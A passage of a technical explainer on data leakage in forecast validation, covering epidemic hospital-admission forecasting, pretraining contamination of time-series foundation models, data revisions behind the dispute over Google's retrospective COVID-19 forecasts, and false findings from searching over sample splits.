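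The harm from including validation data in the scaling depends on the model. An ordinary linear regression with a constant term gives the same forecasts at any scale, so a leaked mean makes no difference. Scaling to a range of 0 to 1 is riskier with a neural network whose output cannot exceed 1. Suppose admissions stay below 200 in the training window but peak at 400 in the validation window. If the forecaster scales using the whole series, the training values stay below 0.5, and the network's highest possible forecast is 400, exactly the future peak. If the forecaster scales using only the training window, the same network can never forecast more than 200.

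Filling in a missing value can reveal the next one. Suppose the count for week 93 is missing, and the counts for weeks 92 and 94 are 100 and 140. Interpolation fills in 120. A model that extends the trend from week 92 to week 93 then forecasts 140 for week 94. This forecast is right only because the filled value was calculated partly from week 94. Repeating the last known count, or marking the value as missing in the model's input, avoids this.

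Some methods first decompose a series into slow and fast components and forecast each one separately. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that one such decomposition, the empirical wavelet transform, uses filters that are symmetric in time. For example, a filter gives the value three months later the same weight as the value three months earlier. If the forecaster decomposes the whole series once, the components near the cutoff therefore contain information from after it. Repeating the decomposition at every origin, using only the data up to that date, prevents this. The components at the end of the series are then less accurate, as they would be in real use.

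Epidemic forecasters meet a simpler version of this problem when they smooth daily case counts with a centred seven-day average,

$$\bar y_t=\frac{y_{t-3}+y_{t-2}+\dots+y_{t+2}+y_{t+3}}{7}.$$

A centered seven-day average includes the three days after its date. Two consecutive averages differ by $(y_{t+3}-y_{t-4})/7$, so if a model is given both averages and the older raw counts, its inputs determine the count three days ahead exactly. A seven-day forecast becomes, in effect, a four-day forecast. If daily changes are independent, so that errors follow the square-root pattern described earlier, the leak can reduce the typical error by about 24 percent at seven days and 5 percent at 28 days. A trailing average, which covers the current day and the six before it, has the same values, but each is assigned to a date three days later, when all seven counts are available.

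Choosing the inputs can also leak information across the cutoff. A forecaster might screen hundreds of internet search terms for those that correlate best with admissions over the whole record, and only then split the data. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends repeating the selection within each training set. It also lists beating chance on randomly assigned outcomes as a warning sign. To test for this, the forecaster can replace the admissions with random numbers and rerun every step. If the model still appears to predict them on repeated runs, information is leaking.

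### Inputs that were not available at the origin

An input has two relevant dates, the one it describes and the one on which somebody published it. Archived files often show only the first. Suppose a mobility index, based on how much people travel, appears ten days after the end of each week. At the end of week 93, the latest available index is for week 91. The forecaster should therefore lag the index by two weeks in both training and validation. (Later revisions to published figures can leak information even when the dates are right.)

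Contest organisers have to enforce the same rule when forecasts run automatically. According to a reply in *Feature data from before the issue date rule still valid?*, a forum thread on the contest platform DrivenData, some programs may run several days after the forecast's official date. A program that downloads the latest data would then have several extra days of data, so entrants may use only data from before the official date.

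Using future data is more tempting with weather, because the archive contains the actual temperature for every week being forecast. Suppose each degree below normal adds three admissions, temperatures typically differ from normal by four degrees, and everything else contributes an error of 10 admissions. Temperature then typically changes admissions by 12. In validation, a model given the actual temperatures has a typical error of 10, which is 36 percent lower than the $\sqrt{10^2+12^2}=15.6$ of a model without them, so the forecaster would choose it. But temperatures four weeks ahead are almost unpredictable, so in real use its error would also be about 15.6.

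The forecaster can avoid this by using archived weather forecasts that meteorologists issued no later than the forecast origin. Holidays and school terms cause no such problem because their dates are known in advance. A score based on the actual weather shows how well the model would do if the weather were known, but it does not estimate the error of a real forecast.

### Other places in the same wave

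A forecaster covering 50 states can legitimately use data from all of them up to the forecast origin, which is very useful if waves reach some states earlier than others. Leakage occurs when the training data for one state continue past the origin of a forecast for another. If the same wave hits both, the first state's outcomes reveal much of what will happen in the second.

Training and validation data can cover the same weeks when the forecaster holds out states instead of dates, for example by training on 40 states over all 104 weeks and testing on the other ten. This can also happen by accident when series start at different times. Suppose one state has reported since week 1 and another since week 53. Holding out the last tenth of each series puts their cutoffs at weeks 93 and 98, so the second state's training data cover the first five weeks of the first state's validation window.

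If the unpredictable parts of two states' weekly counts have a correlation of $r$, knowing one state's outcome can reduce the typical forecast error for the other to as little as $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times its original size. For $r=0.8$ that is 0.6 times, a reduction of 40 percent.

An experiment on public transport in Madrid found an effect of similar size. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rodrigo and Ortiz trained one model on bus, train and road traffic and used it to forecast the metro, which was not in the training data. The average error was 439 when the training series stopped before the metro's test period, and 248, or 43 percent lower, when they continued to the end of that period. Almost all the training series were closely related to the metro, so this is close to a worst case.

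Meyer and colleagues tested a more diluted leak using the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500. In one version the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had an average error of 190, compared with 217 for the other, and did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May the two were equally accurate on average, which suggests that the leak helped specifically with the shock the indices shared. However, all ten runs cover the same crash, and the researchers tuned the two versions on data from different periods.

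The forecaster can prevent this kind of leakage by using the same calendar date as the cutoff for every place and every input. If the model will be used for states with no past data of their own, it is also worth holding out some states, but this cannot replace the common cutoff date.

### Kaggle's COVID-19 leaderboards

In spring 2020, the competition platform Kaggle ran a series of contests to forecast confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths by region, with scores shown on a public leaderboard. In the third contest, the public scoring period, the 14 days from 26 March to 8 April, overlapped the training data. One entrant's notebook, *SEIR-HCD Model*, shows that the training file already contained the outcomes for the first nine of those days for every place. These made up 2,754 of the 4,284 rows in the public period, which had one row for each place and day. Anyone who copied the known counts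 would have made errors only on the remaining five days.

The notebook's author removed the nine days, labelling them "leaking data" in the code, and used them as a validation window. The author refitted the model on the full training file to forecast the later dates, which the public score did not cover.

These later dates, from 9 April onwards, decided the final ranking, so copying known counts gave no advantage there. The forum post *Kaggle COVID19 Competitions* records that Kaggle had closed the first three contests to new entries and was updating their leaderboards with live results. In the fourth, according to Kaggle's *COVID19 Global Forecasting (Week 4)* (2020), entrants forecast 15 April to 14 May, and the organisers also scored them as new data arrived. The overlap could still mislead someone who judged models by the early public scores.

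The contest platform Zindi used a similar design. Entries had to cover every day from 6 March, but Zindi ranked entrants only on data from after submissions closed. Zindi's *Your Final Submission + Competition Closing* (2020) gives the final scoring period as 19 April to 8 June. Entrants cannot directly copy outcomes that do not exist yet, but each of these final rankings still had the weakness of relying on a single forecast origin, which fell during the first wave.

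### Models that have already seen the validation period

A time series foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large collection of series from many fields. It can forecast a new series without being fitted to it, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. The forecaster's cutoff does not affect what the model has already learned. If the hospital downloads a model released after week 104 and tests it on weeks 94 to 104, the developers may have trained it on those counts or on related series from the same weeks.

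Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 of these models and found 401 datasets, only 6 percent of which had never appeared in any model's training data. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same data appear under different names. One electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in another. Developers also rescale datasets or average them over longer periods. Meyer and colleagues argue that daily and hourly versions of one series should count as overlapping because they share trends and seasonal patterns, but some developers treat them as separate.

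Estimates of how much overlap between training and test data inflates scores vary widely. Aksu and co-authors compared an existing version of the model Moirai, whose training data overlapped their benchmark, with a version they retrained without the overlap. In Meyer and colleagues' summary, the overlapping version's percentage error averaged 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones, and the largest model benefited most. These averages are uncertain because the same two blocks of results, which include some of the largest differences, appear under two different datasets in the summary table, probably through a copying error. The two versions were also trained on different collections of data, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap.

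Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found no such advantage for Chronos, another family of models. They matched 299 stretches of daily rainfall from US gauges, value by value, to Chronos's training files, and compared them with 300 stretches covering the same years from nearby gauges that were not in those files. Chronos forecast rainfall slightly worse at the gauges in its training data than at the others. So did five models from other families that, according to their published data lists, had trained on neither group, so the gauges in Chronos's training data were probably just harder to forecast.

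After adjusting for this difficulty, Yang and colleagues calculated that having seen a gauge's record gave an advantage of at most 5.2 to 5.7 percent of the error measure. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5 percent or more, but the upper limit is lower because the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

To find out when a model does memorise its data, Yang and colleagues then added copies of rainfall records to a training set and continued training six models on it. Exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures in five of the models, but were still undetectable after 320 in the small version of Moirai. The researchers estimate that Chronos's original training had covered each day of the rainfall records only about once. Two versions of another model, TimesFM, also forecast a record noticeably better after training on near-copies of it or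 on blends of it with other records.

The rainfall result is only limited reassurance for an epidemic forecaster. Both groups of gauges recorded much the same storms, so the comparison measures only what a gauge's own record added to information from its neighbours. It does not rule out the kind of leakage found in the Madrid and stock market experiments. A COVID-19 wave also affected case counts, deaths, travel and sales in many countries at once, so its effects may appear in a model's training data far more often than any single rainfall record does.

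### The zero-shot label in GIFT-Eval

Benchmark organisers have started to label models by what they trained on. According to the update log for *GIFT-EVAL*, Salesforce AI Research's public benchmark, the organisers added a leaderboard column on 5 August 2025 showing whether a model's training data included any of the test data. They added it after several independent groups asked for fairer comparisons. The log contains no specific case of leakage.

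On 25 August they added "zero-shot" as a separate category of model. To qualify, a model must not have been trained on any test data or on the training part of any GIFT-Eval dataset. The second condition is needed because a model that has trained on the earlier part of a series is not forecasting an unfamiliar series, even if it has never seen the test period.

The developers report this information themselves when they submit a model. *fev-bench* (2025), which describes another benchmark, calls self-reporting the standard practice when all the data are public. To report accurately, developers must know what is in their training data, and the renamed datasets make this difficult. A model can also meet both GIFT-Eval conditions even if it was trained on related series from the test dates.

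### Scoring only data created after the model

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data but testing models only on later data. The test period must begin after the latest date in the training data of any model in the comparison. If the hospital compares three pretrained models whose training data end in weeks 80, 91 and 98, it can test them only on weeks 99 to 104, which is enough for three overlapping four-week forecasts. If a developer does not disclose when the training data end, it is safer to start from the model's release date, which may make the test period even shorter.

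General-purpose language models need the same precaution. A model asked to forecast hospital admissions for January 2022 may have been trained on text about the Omicron wave, and telling it to imagine that the date is December 2021 does not remove that knowledge. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), which introduces the benchmark TimesX, recommends testing a model only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. To study the effect of leakage, the paper splits a test on search trends at June 2024, the cutoff of two language models, and keeps the prompts and the type of data the same on both sides of the split.

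Performance can also change at such a date because the later period is easier or harder to forecast. The TimesX test therefore included two time series models whose training data could not have covered either period, and their results changed by less than 2 percent. Yang and colleagues found a much larger change in the rainfall data, where Chronos forecast rainfall from June 2024 onwards better than older rainfall from gauges it had not trained on. This difference was about twice the one between gauges inside and outside its training data. Comparing only old and new scores would have confused leakage with changes in the weather.

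Some benchmarks now collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did. *Future-only ranking*, for example, lists 47 public models and provides software that time-stamps each run and can block the model's network access. *fev-bench* points out that the organisers of such tests may have to wait months for results. Organisers can instead keep the outcomes of a past period secret, but then they must limit how often people submit, and researchers cannot see which series their model forecasts badly. The hospital can run its own small live test by saving each week's forecasts from every candidate model before the counts arrive.

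## Data revised after the forecast date: the dispute over Google's COVID-19 forecasts

A forecaster can keep every row and input on the correct side of the cutoff and still use later information, because health agencies revise counts they have already published. A file downloaded today shows last winter's admissions with all the corrections made since. Anyone forecasting at the time saw different numbers, and the differences were usually largest in the most recent weeks then available, which matter most for a short-term forecast.

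In 2026 this problem led to a dispute about a Google system that writes forecasting software. Its developers reported that it had beaten the official US forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions, and two epidemic forecasters replied that nearly all of its advantage came from revised data.

### Why the newest counts are the least reliable

Some hospitals report late, so the first count for a week leaves out their patients. Agencies also reclassify cases and correct errors. A count from three months ago already includes most of these changes, while last week's includes hardly any. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) that lower reporting rates by hospitals could make its forecasts less valid.

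Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021), in *Back2Future*, illustrate the problem with successive values for a single week:

| Data vintage | Count for the same week | Share of the final count |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 223 | 55% |
| One week later | 236 | 58% |
| Two weeks later | 236 | 58% |
| Three weeks later | 404 | 100% |

The count did not change between the second and third vintages, so a forecaster might have thought it was final when more than 40 percent of it was still missing.

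Kamarthi and colleagues measured how common such changes were by saving 21 COVID-19 series for US states every week and comparing the first values for June to December 2020 with the final ones. In half of the series, the first value was off by at least 32 percent on average. Deaths were more stable, with first values that were off by about 5 percent on average and took about three weeks to settle, but the national death figure for one week in June 2020 was off by 48 percent. The series also settled at different speeds across states, taking under two weeks on average in Georgia and nearly four in Texas.

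Late reports can also create a false trend. Suppose admissions are steady at 400 a week, and the agency has 60 percent of each week's reports at first, 85 percent a week later, 95 percent after two weeks and all of them after three. The latest four weekly counts are then 400, 380, 340 and 240. A model trained on complete data would produce forecasts as if admissions were falling rapidly.

### How a split by date lets revisions through

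Let $y_t^{(v)}$ be the count for week $t$ in the dataset as it stood in week $v$. A forecaster at origin $s$ has

$$y_1^{(s)},\,y_2^{(s)},\,\dots,\,y_s^{(s)}.$$

Someone who downloads the data in a later week $f$ and keeps only the weeks up to $s$ has $y_1^{(f)},\dots,y_s^{(f)}$ instead. These values describe weeks up to the cutoff, but the differences $y_t^{(f)}-y_t^{(s)}$ come from reports that arrived after week $s$.

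Suppose true weekly admissions change by independent amounts that are typically 10. The first report for the newest week misses the true number by another 10, in an unpredictable direction, and all earlier counts are complete. Model A predicts that next week's admissions will equal the latest count. Model B predicts the average of the latest two counts. Their typical errors one week ahead are as follows:

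| | Validated on revised data | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (latest count) | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Model B (average of two) | 11.2 | 12.2 |

Validation on revised data understates A's error by 29 percent. It also leads to choosing the wrong model, because A scores well by relying on a number that will be unreliable in real use. The understatement shrinks at longer horizons, where most of the error comes from changes in admissions that nobody could have known about. Four weeks ahead, A's typical error is 20 on revised data and 22.4 in real use, an understatement of 11 percent.

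When all the candidate models use the same revised data, they share the unfair advantage, though some may benefit more than others. Comparing a new model with forecasts that other people submitted at the time, as Google did, is worse because only the new model has the corrected counts.

### Google's retrospective test

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes the system, which is called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model receives a description of a task, the data and a scoring rule, and writes a program. ERA runs the program, computes its score and asks the language model for a better version. It keeps every version, so it can return to an earlier one when later rewrites stop raising the score. To choose which program to rewrite next, it weighs each program's score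 against how often it has already tried to improve that program.

The COVID-19 task followed the rules of the CDC's Forecast Hub. Each program predicted weekly hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. For every forecasting period of the 2024/25 season, ERA ran a new search of 2,000 candidate programs. The training data began in August 2020 and ended before a six-week validation window. ERA selected the program with the best WIS in that window and used it to forecast the weeks that followed.

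Over the season, the selected programs, which Aygün and colleagues call Google Retrospective, had a mean WIS of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the CDC's ensemble, an improvement of 11 percent.

The validation windows were in chronological order, but all the data came from one vintage, dated 1 May 2025. The paper's methods section acknowledges "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". When ERA's programs made forecasts as of late December 2024, they used December counts that included four months of corrections, while the teams behind the ensemble had only the first reports.

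Aygün and colleagues also used ERA to recreate eight of the Hub's models from their public descriptions, and then to combine pairs of these replicas into hybrids. ERA chose the programs by their performance on six forecast dates from 22 February to 29 March 2025, and tested them on 5, 12 and 19 April. On those last three dates, 14 methods beat the ensemble, and 10 of them were hybrids.

A separate hold-out of this kind guards against choosing a candidate that scored well by luck, but it could not remove the revisions because it used the same file. By 1 May, even the newest count available for the 19 April forecast was more than two weeks old. If the validation scores covered all four horizons, they also included outcomes up to 19 April, which belong to the hold-out period. The replicas beat the original submissions in six of eight cases, but they too used revised data, which the originals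 did not have. Comparing the hybrids with the replicas is fairer because both used the same file, and 11 of 26 hybrids did better than both of the replicas they combined.

### Where the advantage came from

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the forecasts from Aygün and colleagues and compared them with the ensemble's in 1,430 cases, each one state or territory on one forecast date. For each case, they measured how much the agency later revised the last count available at the time. They grouped the cases by the size of the revision and divided Google Retrospective's mean WIS by the ensemble's in each group. A ratio below 1 means Google Retrospective did better.

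| Revision in percent | Relative WIS | Revision in admissions | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.92 | 1 to 5 | 0.95 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.95 | 5 to 10 | 0.99 |
| 10 to 25 | 0.90 | 10 to 25 | 0.91 |
| More than 25 | 0.69 | More than 25 | 0.81 |
| All cases | 0.89 | All cases | 0.89 |

Google's forecasts had a 31 percent advantage where revisions changed the last count by more than a quarter, and no advantage where they changed it by at most 1 percent. The ratios in the right-hand column imply that roughly three-quarters of the total advantage came from the 19 percent of cases with revisions of more than 25 admissions.

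The nine cases with the biggest revisions accounted for 20 percent of Google's total gain over the ensemble. In those cases, Google's mean WIS was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holidays had disrupted reporting, accounted for 28 percent of the gain. Without the nine cases, Google would still have an advantage of about 9 percent, so the pattern across all the groups is better evidence of leakage than the extreme cases are.

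Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. It could explain even Google's 8 percent advantage where revisions were only 1 to 5 percent, because 5 percent of a large state's count can be dozens of admissions, and the WIS measures errors in admissions. When the cases are grouped by the size of the revision in admissions instead of percent, Google's advantage is at most 5 percent wherever the revision was 10 admissions or fewer. The grouping also considers only revisions to the last count, although agencies revise earlier weeks too.

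The analysis cannot rule out that some of the gain was real. Many of the heavily revised weeks fall around holidays, and Google's programs may have forecast those weeks better for reasons unrelated to the revisions. But the gain disappeared where the data had not changed, which would be a strange coincidence if it came from real skill, so leakage is much more likely to explain most of it. Rerunning ERA's searches on archived vintages of the data would show whether any of the gain was real.

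In their supplement, Aygün and colleagues had attributed the improvement to better prediction under varied conditions and denied that it was a statistical artefact. Bracher and Funk promise to link to any reply to their criticism, but the August 2026 version of their paper doesn't link to one. They still consider it impressive that an automated system matched the ensemble.

They also point out that in the original study's plots, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started well above or below the final counts for the weeks just before, especially for Washington DC and Puerto Rico. This is a warning sign because a good forecaster would have little reason to start from the wrong level unless the data showed a different level at the time. Readers can look for such jumps in any retrospective comparison, even without the old data.

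### The 2025/26 season in real time

Google's team then tested a revised system on outcomes that had not happened yet. According to Google Research (2026), the team began submitting weekly flu forecasts when the CDC's challenge opened in November 2025, and also joined the Hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The CDC's flu forecasts at the end of May include the team's entry, Google_SAI-FluEns (CDC, 2026).

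Martinson, Brenner and colleagues report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) that the system's forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for the three diseases. Google submitted every forecast before the outcome, so it had no access to future revisions. Bracher and Funk call this performance convincing and say the model topped the leaderboard for all three diseases.

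This result is compatible with their criticism. Their reanalysis showed that the 2024/25 test was not good evidence of an advantage, but the method may still have had one. Where revisions were negligible, Google Retrospective was about as accurate as the ensemble, so a later version would have needed only a small improvement to beat the ensemble.

The system had also changed. A single program made the forecasts for each period in the first study, but Martinson and colleagues combined many programs into an ensemble for the second. Combining forecasts reduces the error when one program relies too heavily on an incomplete count or a trend that is about to end.

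Results also vary from year to year. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that no single type of model consistently outperformed the others, but the CDC's ensemble ranked among the best forecasts every season. Beating that ensemble in real time is therefore a demanding test, but one season is a small sample, even with three diseases and about 50 states.

The margins in the two seasons are not directly comparable either. The first study measured the WIS in admissions, while the rankings that Google Research published for 2025/26 use the logarithm of the counts. On the logarithmic scale, predicting 200 admissions when 400 occur adds about as much to the score as predicting 20 when 40 occur, so large states no longer dominate the average.

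Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, consulted on the project and co-wrote the second paper. His involvement matters less than it would in a retrospective study, because the forecasts have public time stamps and other researchers can rescore them. RSV had no public leaderboard in April 2026, and Google relied on its own analysis.

### Which vintage to train on and which to score against

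For each forecast, the forecaster should train the model and make the prediction using the dataset exactly as it stood on the forecast date, then later score the forecast against counts that have settled. Aygün and colleagues used the 1 May 2025 version of the dataset for all three steps, but it was suitable only for scoring.

Using the right vintage prevents leakage, but a mismatch remains within it. The older training rows contain complete counts, while the newest inputs, from which the model must forecast, are incomplete. If the forecaster has an archive of past vintages, each training row can instead contain the inputs as they looked at the time. For a row with origin $t$ and horizon $h$, in a model trained at $s$, the pairing is

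$$\big(y_t^{(t)},\,y_{t-1}^{(t)},\,y_{t-2}^{(t)},\dots\big)\;\longrightarrow\;y_{t+h}^{(s)}.$$

The model can then learn that later revisions usually raise the first count. In the earlier example of late reporting, it would learn that a first count of 240 after steady weeks usually means about 400 admissions.

The target comes from the latest vintage available at $s$, because that is the best information a real forecaster would have about past outcomes. The newest targets are still incomplete, so the forecaster should correct them or leave them out. If counts take three weeks to become complete, the newest usable row for a four-week forecast has its origin seven weeks before $s$.

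Scoring against first reports would be quicker, but it rewards models for predicting both the epidemic and the reporting delay. When Kamarthi and colleagues scored leading COVID-19 models against both first reports and final counts, the first reports made the models look more accurate than they were. The average error in weekly deaths per state was 9.6 lower on first reports, and in Texas it was 22.6 lower.

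Forecasters also have to decide when a count is final. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that won the CDC's 2023/24 flu challenge. The team scored it on the data released on 1 May 2024, the last complete release before hospitals stopped being required to report. By then the December counts had settled for months, but the April counts for only days or weeks. It is best to fix the scoring date in advance, so that nobody can choose the version of the data that favours their model, and to leave enough time after the last target week for its counts to be revised.

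An archive may need to record the time of each release as well as the date. In 2023/24, the CDC published new hospital data at about noon on Wednesdays, and forecasts were due the same day. A forecaster using a file dated the previous day would have data one week older than the real competitors had. In April 2024 one release came a day late, and the organisers extended the deadline so that teams could use it.

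The archive also has to cover every input. Kamarthi and colleagues found that data on travel and on symptoms reported in online surveys also changed after publication, in some cases more than the official health statistics. A forecaster who combines archived admissions with today's version of a mobility index is still using some information from after the forecast date.

### Forecasting from incomplete counts

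For many periods and places, nobody saved the old vintages. The simplest precaution is then to move the cutoff back at every origin, in both validation and real use, so that the model ignores the newest counts. If deaths settle within three weeks, a model that never uses the last three weeks gains little from later revisions. However, its four-week forecast then extends seven weeks past the last count it uses.

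Dropping the newest week's count would help only if the typical revision were larger than a typical week's change in admissions. In the example with models A and B, a forecaster who uses only the previous week's count has a typical error of 14.1, the same as model A. Model B, which gives the two counts equal weight, has a smaller error than a forecast from either count alone. With daily data, a forecaster loses much less by dropping two or three unreliable days.

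Ray, Wang and colleagues used a similar compromise in the first week of the 2023/24 season, when they learned that the latest counts were tentative. They gave equal weight to a forecast from all the data and one that left out the last count. From the second week on, they used all the data. In December, when the newest release was missing some reports from Massachusetts, they withdrew their forecast for that state, and the CDC did not score any team for Massachusetts.

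### Estimating the missing reports

A forecaster with some record of past revisions can estimate how much is missing. If first reports have averaged 60 percent of the final count, dividing a first report of 240 by 0.6 gives 400. This removes the false downward trend, but the reporting rate varies. If hospitals reported faster than usual that week and 240 is 75 percent of the total, the true number is 320 and the estimate is 25 percent too high. The forecast should include this uncertainty. With reporting rates between 50 and 75 percent, the starting level could be anywhere from 320 to 480, so a forecast range that treats 400 as exact would be too narrow.

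Such errors can persist. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) compares estimates made during the 2025 season with those made at its end. The real-time estimates of expected COVID-19 hospitalisations were too high in most rounds of reporting, while those for influenza and RSV were closer to the final figures. A correction that works for one disease may therefore fail for another in the same country and season.

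Kamarthi and colleagues built a more elaborate correction, a neural network called Back2Future. It learns how past values changed between vintages, looks for similar patterns across states and data sources, and adjusts another model's forecast accordingly. They retrained it each week using only the revisions known by then. On forecasts of deaths from January to June 2021, it reduced the average error of five leading Hub forecasts by about 7 percent. It reduced the error of the Hub's ensemble by 5.3 percent two weeks ahead and 4.4 percent four weeks ahead.

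Simpler networks without the revision history produced worse forecasts in most cases, which suggests that the history itself was useful. The gains were smaller than many of the revisions because revisions to deaths were usually modest by that time, and because much of a forecast's error comes from the future course of the epidemic and can't be removed by correcting past counts. A correction learned from old revisions can fail when an agency changes its reporting system.

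### Leaving out heavily revised cases

Once forecasts exist, a forecaster can check whether the result depends on revisions by scoring only the cases where revisions were small. Ray, Wang and colleagues did this for Flusion, excluding every state and date for which the last available count later changed by 10 or more admissions. Flusion still ranked first, so its lead didn't depend on handling bad data better, or on luck with it. Leakage wasn't a concern because they had submitted Flusion's forecasts in real time.

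Google Retrospective's advantage falls from 11 percent to 2 percent (a relative WIS of 0.98) in the 61 percent of cases where the last count changed by 10 admissions or fewer, according to Bracher and Funk's figures. With a limit of 10 percent instead of 10 admissions, the advantage is 6 percent, because that limit keeps large states whose counts changed by dozens of admissions.

This check requires at least a record of the last count at each forecast origin, and it cannot replace a proper test with old vintages. A limit measured in admissions removes mostly large states and busy weeks, often the ones that matter most to hospitals, so the remaining score reflects the model's performance in small states and quiet periods. The check also doesn't remove any leakage from revisions to earlier weeks.

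### Live submission

Submitting forecasts before the outcomes are known prevents this kind of leakage completely, and Bracher and Funk recommend it as the best way to compare a new model with the Hubs. Every team works with whatever the agency has published by the deadline, so forecasters don't have to reconstruct which data were available.

Live testing makes a team wait for results, and the team may change its model during the season. Ray, Wang and colleagues added a component to Flusion in the eighth week, so the season's score covers slightly different versions of the model. To find out afterwards which parts had helped, they recreated the missing forecasts with the data that would have been available at each date. Teams that test live therefore still need archived vintages, both for this kind of analysis and to choose a model before the season starts.

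A hospital can start its own archive by saving a dated copy of every file it downloads. Back2Future's improvement levelled off after about six weeks of recorded revisions, so even a short archive can help correct new counts. To validate a model through a winter peak, when holidays delay reports and admissions change quickly, the hospital needs an archive that covers at least one winter.

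## Choosing the split or the model after seeing the scores

A score can be misleading even when all the data used to compute it were available on the forecast date. Suppose a hospital forecaster has fitted two models, compares them on the last 10, 20 and 40 weeks, and reports the window in which the newer model does best. If the models are equally good and the weekly differences between their errors are independent and normally distributed, the newer model has a 50 percent chance of being ahead in any one window, but a 71 percent chance of being ahead in at least one of the three. Each split keeps the training and validation data apart, but the forecaster has used the validation scores to choose the split.

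### How searching over cutoffs inflates false findings

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how much this search matters for a common statistical test. The test compares a simple regression with a larger one that adds more predictors. The analyst re-estimates both models every period on all the data so far and compares their squared errors after the split. The result is a p-value, the probability of an advantage at least this large for the larger model if the added predictors are worthless. Researchers often count a p-value below 5 percent as a finding, so worthless predictors should pass one time in twenty.

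Hansen and Timmermann simulated worthless predictors and took the smallest p-value over all splits that put 10 to 90 percent of the data in the first training window. The table shows how often this p-value fell below the threshold.

| Extra predictors | 1% threshold | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 22.0% | 38.0% |

With one extra predictor, testing every split at the 5 percent threshold produces about as many false findings as running three independent tests. Neighbouring splits share most of their data, which keeps the number from being larger.

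Searching over splits is most likely to produce false findings when the evaluation samples are short. Searching only the splits that hold out between 10 and 20 percent of the data raises the rate of false findings from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. For the 104-week hospital record, these splits have cutoffs from roughly week 83 to week 93. The rate rises largely because short windows overlap less, relative to their length. If weekly differences in error are independent, the average over the last 90 weeks has a correlation of 0.94 with the average over the last 80. The correlation is only 0.71 between the last 20 weeks and the last 10, so moving the cutoff is more likely to change the result by chance.

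Longer evaluation samples also give the test more power to detect a predictor that really helps. Suppose the predictor's true coefficient is three times its standard error in the full record. According to Hansen and Timmermann's formula, a test at the 5 percent threshold will detect it about 80 percent of the time if the analyst holds out the last 90 percent of the data, 67 percent of the time with the last half, and 45 percent with the last tenth.

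Based on these figures, an early split is better for testing whether a predictor matters. The figures are based on the assumption that the relationship is stable and the analyst keeps re-estimating the model. An early split is less suitable for estimating the error of the model that will be deployed, because many of the scores come from versions trained on little data.

### A test that allows for the search

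Hansen and Timmermann propose a test that remains valid even if the analyst has tried every split. It computes a p-value for each split, takes the smallest, and compares it with the smallest p-values that worthless predictors produce in simulations. With one extra predictor and splits from 10 to 90 percent, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level, and below 2.9 percent at the 10 percent level. Dividing 5 percent by the number of splits, a standard correction for multiple tests, would require a p-value below 0.006 percent for 815 monthly splits. This would be far too strict because the tests overlap so much.

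They applied the test to monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, and the benchmark used the average past return as its forecast. The p-values were consistently below 5 to 10 percent for evaluation periods starting between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not significant for earlier or later starts. The smallest p-value overall was 3.4 percent, which would be significant in an ordinary test but is not significant even at the 10 percent level after allowing for the search over start dates.

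A second model used the dividend yield (dividends over the past year divided by the share price). Its smallest p-value was below 0.1 percent, so the result was still significant after the correction. The evidence was strongest for evaluation periods starting in the mid-1930s or from the late 1990s onwards, which shows that a real result can still vary a lot with the split.

In the inflation example, Hansen and Timmermann used data from 1960 to 2007 to test whether adding four summary measures of 131 economic series improved a forecast based on the last two months of US inflation. The p-values were close to 100 percent when the evaluation started at the earliest dates. They fell below 10 percent for starts between 1980 and 1982, after the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy, and fluctuated for later starts. A researcher who happened to start the evaluation in the 1980s could have concluded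 that the extra measures helped.

The paper gives the smallest inflation p-value as 2.3 percent in one place and 1.8 percent in another. After correction, neither is significant at the 5 percent level, and only 1.8 percent is significant at the 10 percent level, which requires a value below 2.0 percent. For four extra predictors, the paper gives the threshold for the 5 percent level as 0.1 percent, which is probably a mistake, since its own simulations imply a threshold just under 1 percent. When the researchers used only data from 1983 onwards, the smallest p-value was 3.5 percent, which is not significant at either level.

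A predictor that fails the corrected test may still have been useful for a time. This may be true of the default spread, since earlier studies had found that stock returns were especially predictable after the oil shock of the 1970s. The test accounts for the possibility that a split was favourable by luck, but it cannot distinguish luck from a relationship that later disappeared.

### Searching over training windows

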